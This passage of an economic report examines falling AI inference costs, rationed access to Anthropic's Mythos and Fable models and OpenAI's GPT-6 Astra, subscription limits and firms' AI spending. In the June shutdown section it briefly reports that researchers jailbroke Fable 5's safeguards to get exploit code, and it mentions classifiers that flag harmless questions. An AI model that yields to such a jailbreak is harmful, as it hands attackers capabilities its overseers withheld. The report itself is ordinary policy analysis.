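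The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions, 11.7 on the mathematics and 4.7 on the software faults. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. Gundlach and colleagues put the overall rate at five- to tenfold a year. They attribute a threefold annual fall to more efficient algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

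High scores became cheaper much faster than low ones. On the science questions, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of one in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. This is good news for people waiting for a new capability to become affordable.

But the cost of using the record-holding model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year across the three tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may therefore become concentrated among users with large budgets. The range is uncertain because only five to seven models set records on each test.

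Both trends can hold at once. Suppose that the price of any given score falls tenfold a year, and that each year's new record takes 50 times as much computing as the previous record:

| Score | Cost per task, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 75% | not yet possible | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 85% | not yet possible | not yet possible | $25.00 |

In every row, the price falls tenfold each year, while the price of the best performance rises from $1 to $5 to $25. If a person does the task for $3, the best AI is cheaper in year 1 and more expensive in years 2 and 3. A customer who accepts the previous year's best performance always pays less than $3.

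Higher spending contributed much more to progress on the science test than on the other two, mathematics and software. For the models in the main estimates, science scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. The difference may be because developers had improved mathematics and software skills through training, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each use.

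### AI agents and an engineer's wage

Programming has an obvious hourly wage, unlike answering science questions. To compare AI agents with a $120-an-hour engineer, Ord uses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ord divides the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate.

An engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but an AI agent's costs rise slowly at first and then very steeply as tasks approach the limit of what it can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as the engineer, on two-hour tasks. The released o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. xAI's Grok 4 went from 40 cents an hour to $13. At these limits, the agents also fail half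 the time.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and called this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising. If so, forecasts based on what agents can do will give too early a date for when it is worth paying them to do it.

The absolute figures are probably too high, partly because METR used the prices of the older o1 for OpenAI's models in its chart. Dividing a budget by a time horizon can also overstate the hourly cost, because the budget has to be big enough for the longest tasks that the agent occasionally completes, and many ordinary tasks use only a fraction of it. A firm that stopped unpromising attempts early could pay much less per hour than Ord's method implies, so the evidence that agents cost more than engineers is weak even for 2025.

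More recent measurements show the same pattern as the worked example. The research company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led it with 60 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* puts Sol at $1.04 a task, which implies about $3 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that by September Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 59, for $0.58 a task at a temporary discount. Fable 5 cost about five times as much per task as this model, which scored one point less, though most businesses could afford $3 a task.

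### What a cost per task leaves out

The most favourable comparison with human pay comes from OpenAI. Its GDPval test covers office tasks from 44 occupations. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat human experts in 70.9% of comparisons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's estimate that the model worked more than eleven times as fast as the experts at less than 1% of their cost.

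For these tasks, somebody had already decided what needed doing and written clear instructions, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. Somebody must also check the result, and *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for complex tasks checking costs more than the computing.

Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour for an eight-hour job, and an AI can attempt it for $8, or 1% of the expert's $800. Half the attempts fail, and the expert needs four hours to check each one. Each success then takes two attempts on average and costs $816, slightly more than hiring the expert. Free inference would save only $16. If checking took half an hour, each success would cost $116. The cost of inference limits access to AI mainly where answers are quick to check or inference is very expensive.

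Test conditions can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. People can solve every game, but the scoring penalises unnecessary moves, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The cost of "human-level performance" therefore depends on which people the model is compared with.

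### Where the best AI still costs more than a person

Unfamiliar games, where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, are the clearest current example of AI that works but costs more than a person. Agents may also have cost as much as engineers on the longest programming tasks they could complete in 2025. AI is much cheaper than people for well-specified office work, shorter programming tasks and now both sets of grid puzzles, at least before including the cost of checking the output.

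The expensive phase has been short where there is enough data to measure it. The cost of scoring about 75% on the original puzzles fell from $26 to $0.49 in eleven months, well below the $5 paid to people. The higher score still cost about $44 then but had fallen to $0.67 by July 2026 at the latest, so AI cost more than people at that level for between eleven and nineteen months. If prices had fallen five- to tenfold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, o3's 900-fold premium would have lasted three to four years. Astra's 19-fold premium on the games would last about 15 to 22 months at the same rate.

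In office work, AI seems to have been cheap to run as soon as it reached expert level. GPT-5.2 was the first model that OpenAI considered expert-level on GDPval, and OpenAI estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as the experts. Human-level AI therefore doesn't have to be costly at first. A costly period seems most likely when a developer uses enormous amounts of inference to get a result that its model can't yet reach easily, as OpenAI did with o3. Developers would have the strongest reason to do that for work such as scientific research, where getting an answer a year early could be worth far more than a researcher's salary.

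## Claude Mythos in 2026: a costly model released to selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting serious security flaws in software. The model was expensive to run, but a software company that finds such a flaw before an attacker does may save far more than it spent on the search. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, citing the danger, though sceptics suspected a shortage of chips. The US government soon wanted a say in who could use it. By November the price had fallen by two-thirds, so it is now possible to see which limits on access went away with the high price and which remained.

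### A leaked draft and fifty organisations

Anthropic revealed the model by accident when it left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described one of them, a draft announcement. In it, Anthropic called Mythos its most powerful model so far and said it was larger than the existing Opus models, expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

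In the draft, Anthropic also warned about security. It believed that Mythos was far ahead of other models at attacking software, and planned to release it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. The company had therefore written down two reasons for a slow release before outsiders began to argue about which was the real one.

The official announcement on 7 April gave only the security reason. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduces a programme of that name with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system or disable it. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known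 for its security. Another was 16 years old, in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It said it first needed safeguards that could recognise and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less capable model. It mentioned cost only when giving the model's price, which was $25 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the text it writes).

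Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits before that price applied, or about $2 million for each of fifty organisations. It chose them because many other people depended on their software. The credits let an open-source foundation take part without a budget like Apple's.

### The White House objection

The National Security Agency, which bought a customised Stretch supercomputer in the 1960s, was also an early user of Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* cites two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses. How the agency used the model is unclear. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

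By late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of around 120, and the White House opposed the plan. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, an adviser on AI, was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new supply deals, but the chips would take time to arrive.

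The government, a customer that already had access, was complaining about shortage. It did not want private companies competing with it for the same chips.

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". A rough calculation suggests that this was plausible for a programme of this size. At about $3 an hour for an H100, $100 million pays for 33 million hours, or about 15,000 chips running continuously for three months. If 120 organisations each used $2 million of Mythos in that time, they would need about 37,000 chips. OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A developer with a fifth of that would have needed only about a tenth of its chips for Glasswing. The true figure would be lower if Anthropic's price included a profit, and higher if the price was below cost or if everyone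 ran their scans at the same time.

The security concern was better supported. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. If fifty carefully chosen organisations could not contain the model, containing it would probably be harder with 120.

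### Two hundred partners and a public version

Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join, twice the number of organisations the White House had objected to. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks but did not explain how the objection over capacity had been resolved. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of countries, all on friendly terms with the United States, including Japan, India, Germany and Canada.

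About 200 organisations was still very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic said it could not yet offer these capabilities to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built good enough safeguards.

On 9 June, one week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were good enough and released two versions of a new model. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, to the organisations in Glasswing. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

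The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead if a classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or if someone seems to be collecting Fable's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would flag some harmless questions. In early data, though, more than 95% of sessions never triggered them, so for most work the public could now use what was effectively Mythos 5. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

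Anthropic acknowledged that a shortage of chips limited access to Fable 5. Customers who paid by the token got full access at once. Subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, would have it for two weeks at no extra cost, then have to buy credits until Anthropic had "sufficient capacity" to restore it to their plans. A flat fee gives heavy users no reason to limit their use, so a supplier short of chips would want to drop flat-fee access first.

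### The June shutdown

These arrangements lasted three days. On the afternoon of 12 June the government issued an export control ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would turn both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed such checks.

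The government's concern was a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it also reported that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

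The cost of running the models did not change between 9 and 12 June, and customers were still willing to pay. The shutdown resulted solely from a refusal by the government, not by the company that owned the chips.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what its letter called "certain trusted partners". Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month. Park (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* that the clearance also covered non-American staff at the approved organisations. A foreigner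 at an approved American company could therefore use the model before a company in Germany could.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic was "coordinating" with the government to restore their access, even though the legal order no longer applied.

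Anthropic made some concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, along with "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Subscribers got less access to Fable than before. They could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, and then had to buy credits.

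### Who approves the partners?

In July CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use new models. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic would need Washington's agreement before it gave a partner access, and so would OpenAI, which had a similar group of selected users. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes this as a transfer of power from the developers to the government. Quartz (2026) includes a denial from a White House official, who said that the government did not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". (Quartz also has Fable 5 still under restriction, nearly three weeks after it had returned.)

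Anthropic describes Gold Eagle in yet another way. Its August post, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), lists Gold Eagle among coordinated efforts to fix vulnerabilities. But the same post says Anthropic was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with" the US government.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House would share its framework for vetting models before release only with a select group of companies. An organisation denied access to a model may therefore be unable to find out who refused it or why.

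The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In late June the government certainly approved a list, because an export control barred Anthropic from serving anyone else abroad, or any foreigner at home. Cooperation since then may have been formally voluntary, but the government had already shut down Anthropic's best products once without notice. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. A company in that position would probably clear its partner list with Washington even if no law required it.

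Limited access seems to have affected allied governments too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the April version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to please the administration. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Anthropic did not publicly explain the British omission, which may be an exception rather than a policy.

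### Access and prices in December 2026

Since the summer, Anthropic has widened access to Mythos mainly by providing the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give Mythos instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic has also begun working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

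Organisations must be vetted to get direct access to Mythos. In October Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. A similar programme exists for life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is available only to organisations vetted through these programmes, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

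The table gives the cost of a job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. That might be a search through about a million lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of input | Cost of output | Total | Who could use it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 / $125 | $250 | $250 | $500 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
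| Mythos 5, June | $10 / $50 | $100 | $100 | $200 | Glasswing members |
| Fable 5, June | $10 / $50 | $100 | $100 | $200 | Anyone, with safeguards |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $80 | $80 | $160 | Vetted organisations |

A fall from $500 to $160 in seven months is about sevenfold a year, in the middle of the five- to tenfold range that Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed test score. The models also improved over those months, so the price of matching what Mythos Preview could do in April has probably fallen even faster. However, these are prices per token, and a newer model may use more or fewer tokens on the same job. The prices also don't show what Anthropic pays to run the model, since Anthropic could have set the first price high to discourage demand or low to attract it.

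Even the April price was low compared with the cost of skilled work. At Ord's $120 an hour, $500 pays for a little over four hours of an engineer's time, and $160 for 80 minutes. A thorough search of a large system might take a hundred such jobs, which would have cost $50,000 in April. Many hospitals and water companies would have struggled to afford that, but thousands of businesses could have paid it, so price alone would not have kept the number of users at fifty.

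### Danger or cost?

A more serious cost explanation than price is that Anthropic did not have enough chips to offer Mythos to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes how this suspicion grew during the spring, as customers complained that Anthropic's services were unreliable and outside analysts questioned whether Mythos was as fearsome as advertised. Anthropic maintained that it restricted access purely for safety.

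The leaked draft is the best evidence against "purely". Anthropic had planned to make Mythos much more efficient before any general release, and the general release came with a 60% price cut. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic was considering a huge fundraising round, partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. When Fable 5 reached the public, Anthropic limited subscribers' use, saying it lacked capacity, even though the model was much cheaper than Mythos Preview. The company probably could not have served the more expensive version to the same public in April.

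This is consistent with the spokesperson's statement about compute, which was a reply to a question about 70 more companies. Anthropic could have had plenty of chips to serve 120 organisations but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of people.

There is also good evidence of the danger, some of it from outside Anthropic. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic also gave free use of the model to selected organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, which fits a concern about danger. If it had only been short of chips, it could have raised the price, as it later did for heavy users of Fable 5 by making them buy credits.

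Some commentators suspected a commercial motive instead. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to the view that Anthropic frightens people as marketing, and notes that a model supposedly too dangerous for the public was on sale, with guardrails, two months later. The timing looks convenient, particularly since Anthropic had said only a week before that release that nobody had built the necessary safeguards. But a real danger can also be good publicity, and the British test result did not depend on Anthropic's marketing.

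Danger and cost can't be fully separated as explanations for the limited access during the nine weeks between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, because the safeguards and the lower price arrived on the same day. Either one would probably have prevented a general release in April. Danger better explains why the first group was so small and why Anthropic chose those members.

The evidence is much clearer after 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model at the same price, and presumably needed about the same number of chips for each answer. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anybody but Mythos 5 only to organisations it had approved, so cost cannot account for the difference in access. The August changes also suggest that cost was not the reason. Letting every Enterprise customer scan code with Mythos uses more of Anthropic's chips, but it doesn't let a customer direct the model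 at somebody else's system. If Anthropic had had twice as many chips, it might have returned Fable 5 to ordinary subscriptions, but it would still have required the same checks for Mythos.

The vetting, Fable's blocks on risky requests and the government's part in deciding who joins have therefore all remained after the price fell. Most of the model's abilities reached the public after nine weeks, but its full cybersecurity abilities are still restricted eight months after the first release, even though the example job now costs less than a third of what it did. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of them does, attackers who could not pass Anthropic's checks could use that company's model instead.

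## GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: rationing by price, quota and closed sign-ups

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that can fill in forms and work through web pages as an office worker does, but faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, but OpenAI offered Astra to anyone paying at least $20 a month. A week after the launch, OpenAI stopped selling its most expensive personal plan because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand.

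### Ways to share out too little capacity

Suppose a supplier can run 1,000 tasks an hour, its customers want 2,000, and new chips will take months to arrive. Until then the supplier has to decide which tasks to run, and each way of deciding favours different people.

| Method | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | The supplier, and customers with money | Customers with small budgets, however useful their work |
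| Sell tiers of speed or quality | Customers who will pay extra for the best service | Customers left with the slower or weaker service |
| Cap each customer's usage | Light users, who rarely reach the cap | Heavy users |
| Run a queue | Customers who can wait | Customers with deadlines |
| Close sign-ups | Existing customers | Newcomers, even if they would pay more |
| Choose customers | Organisations the supplier or a government trusts | Organisations it distrusts or has never heard of |

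A higher price leads people to drop their least valuable tasks first. It also brings in money for more chips, which a queue doesn't. But it measures value by what a customer will pay, so a hedge fund can outbid a hospital.

A flat subscription fee doesn't limit how much each subscriber uses, so a supplier with subscribers usually needs caps as well. OpenAI used every method in the table except an ordinary queue, though its caps still made some people wait.

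### The launch and the limits on cyber capability

Some of the limits on Astra came from safety concerns rather than scarce chips. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under the company's safety rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

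Ordinary customers therefore got a version that was more likely to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to add more defenders later through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users. Fortune (2026) reports that even approved Daybreak customers got a version meant for common defensive tasks.

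Paying more did not remove these limits. OpenAI's credit rate card lists GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, at twice Astra's price per token, but only approved customers can buy it. OpenAI would presumably have kept that rule even with twice as many chips.

Sources differ on why only a limited set of organisations got Astra on the first day. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says businesses could use the time to fix vulnerabilities, while Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026) says OpenAI wanted time to expand its computing capacity. Notebookcheck reports that on 4 September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the rollout had reached subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. A head start of a day was too short to fix much software or install many chips. The weeks of delay before the launch were a more serious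 security restriction, and they applied to all outside customers.

### OpenAI runs short

OpenAI began tightening its limits before Astra arrived. Subscribers have one weekly allowance for its two agent products, Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for office tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *Bad news*, reports that on 25 August OpenAI went back to dividing this allowance into five-hour windows for Plus subscribers, a practice it had dropped after GPT-5.6 came out. Subscribers to the Pro plans, then $100 and $200 a month, were exempt.

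A five-hour limit spreads demand out. A supplier needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many may be idle at night. If subscribers can't use a week's allowance in one afternoon, the peak is lower, even if they use as much over the week. Sottiaux said the limit would help OpenAI manage its computing resources. He also said that new and casual users often used up their weekly allowance by accident and were then confused. That may be true, but it is also a convenient reason for restricting the cheaper plan first.

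Astra made the shortage much worse. On 9 September Sottiaux called demand "unprecedented" and warned that OpenAI might have to pause new Pro subscriptions. The next day OpenAI closed the $200 plan to new subscribers and to people upgrading from cheaper plans. Existing subscribers kept their service.

The $200 plan included 20 times as much usage as Plus for ten times the price. If subscribers on both plans used their full allowances, OpenAI earned half as much from the $200 plan for the same capacity. Sottiaux said this plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems, and described the pause in sign-ups as "the smallest step that allows us to continue giving the broadest access possible". If these figures are a fair guide, it was also the step that lost OpenAI the least revenue for the capacity it saved. Heavy users who had not yet joined lost the bulk discount, but they could still get Astra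 on the $100 plan.

OpenAI had also paused sign-ups to Plus in November 2023, after a surge in demand. According to OpenAI figures cited by Osmonbekov, the company's computing capacity then grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Despite this nearly tenfold increase, capacity ran short again because customers had found many more uses for it.

### The $500 plan and the smaller $200 plan

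OpenAI reopened the $200 plan on 29 September on worse terms. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would include half as much Work and Codex usage from 30 October. New subscribers got the lower allowance immediately. OpenAI promised not to put a five-hour limit on the plan, and on the same day launched a $500 plan with the highest usage and the fastest service, Ultrafast.

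OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient models, not to a shortage of chips. The September version of its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says the lower allowance was "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". This explanation is partly plausible, because GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI announced that day, costs half as many credits per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. A subscriber who switched from the older Sol model to the newer one could do about the same work with half the allowance, but a subscriber who wanted Astra would apparently have got half as much of it. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted the new tiers as a sign of scarcity, and the sign-up pause earlier in the month gives that reading some support.

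Faster replies cost more partly because a chip usually does the most work when it handles many users' requests together, and speeding up replies means serving fewer users on each chip. Astra on Ultrafast uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate. After the allowance runs out, Ultrafast costs six times the standard number of credits, which OpenAI sells for extra usage. At six times the standard token price, a job that normally costs $200 would cost $1,200.

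### What each plan buys

OpenAI publishes only some of the information needed to compare the plans. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed five times Plus's limits for $100 and 20 times for a higher price. By October, OpenAI no longer published these multiples, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro*. The table applies the later changes to these multiples, on the assumption that they still held in September.

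| Plan | Usage in early September (Plus = 1) | Usage per dollar then (Plus = 1) | Per dollar under the planned cut | Per dollar since 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pro, $100 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pro, $200 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pro, $500 | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

On these assumptions, the September plan would have removed the bulk discount, so a dollar would have bought exactly the same amount of Work and Codex usage on each of the three cheaper plans. That seems a reasonable way to treat small customers during a shortage.

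The $500 plan would need 50 times Plus's usage to match the best rate in the table. If it offers that much, a subscriber who used Astra only on Ultrafast could do about six times as much work as a Plus subscriber, for 25 times the price. The rest of the money would pay for speed, which could be worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise be waiting.

### The reversal and GPT-6.2

The cut never took effect for existing $200 subscribers. After complaints, Sottiaux announced on 29 October that OpenAI was cancelling it and doubling usage on the Pro plans (McNeal 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). According to the current version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, however, only the reduced allowance doubled on the $200 plan. This brought newer subscribers back to the old level, but subscribers who had never lost that level got nothing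 extra.

Plus subscribers got nothing either, and their five-hour limit remained. The $100 plan now appears to include twice as much usage per dollar as Plus. OpenAI may have had more chips by then, or may have decided that losing its heaviest users to a rival would cost more than serving them. The reason isn't clear from its announcement. Sottiaux also promised better models and efficiency improvements that would let subscribers do more with each allowance.

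OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Subscribers to the $200 plan can use Ultrafast with the new Sol in Codex, so some of the fastest service is available for less than $500. In November OpenAI told customers that it had been deducting too little from their allowances for some GPT-6.2 requests. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) explains that after the correction customers reached their limits sooner at the same price, and that OpenAI's email gave no figures. It is very hard for customers to tell how much an undisclosed allowance has shrunk, whereas they can see a price rise immediately.

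### Is it still the same Coke?

When Ord compared the best AI to Coca-Cola, he implied that ordinary people could afford it and that rich people couldn't buy a better one. Astra is a good test of whether either is still true, because OpenAI sold it at prices from $20 to $500 a month.

Plus subscribers kept access to Astra. In its guide to Astra usage, OpenAI estimates that they can send roughly 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours through Work or Codex, compared with 15 to 150 for GPT-6 Sol, though a weekly limit may stop them sooner. OpenAI does not describe a weaker version of Astra for Plus, so in these products the $20 and $500 plans differ mainly in volume and speed.

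The difference is larger in ordinary chat, where Plus doesn't include GPT-6 Pro, an option powered by Astra. Dupple also lists higher reasoning settings for Pro subscribers, and room for 400,000 tokens of text at a time in reasoning mode, compared with 256,000 on Plus. A richer user can therefore get more reasoning on a single question or have the AI process a longer set of documents, which is the kind of inequality Ord predicted.

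The largest gap in access is below $20. Neither the free plan nor Go, OpenAI's $8 plan, includes Astra. In chat, Go subscribers get GPT-6 Luna, a small model whose tokens cost a hundredth as much as Astra's on OpenAI's rate card. Even before Astra, OpenAI's terms for Go allowed temporary restrictions during high demand. Constantin cites OpenAI's figures of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and just over 35 million people who build with Work and Codex, about 3% of the total. Most of the others had never had Astra, so they did not lose access to it in September.

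People could still buy small amounts of Astra through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use its models and charges by the token. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5. The rate card for an older billing system lists an average Astra message in Codex at about 16 credits. That is about 64 cents at four cents a credit, the value that matches the API price.

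At 64 cents a message, ordinary people can still afford to ask the best model OpenAI sells to the general public an occasional question, so Ord's argument is too pessimistic if it means that they can no longer buy it at all. But the argument is right about regular use, since 100 messages every working day would cost about $1,300 a month, and a single search through a million lines of code could cost $200.

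## Which businesses can afford the strongest models

Few people would pay $1,300 a month to use GPT-6 Astra heavily at work, but for an employer that is a modest addition to a programmer's salary. Businesses are therefore the most likely large-scale buyers of the strongest models. So far only a small minority spend heavily, and many of those are startups using their investors' money.

### Who spends the money

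The most detailed payment data come from Ramp, which handles cards and bills for more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp's measure of AI spending includes subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens bought through an API, and rented chips, according to TechInformed. The table gives the median monthly spending per employee in each group. The figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and a later revision in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

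| 2026 | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June report | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

In October the top group spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. A monthly budget of $16.32 per employee buys about 25 Astra messages at 64 cents each.

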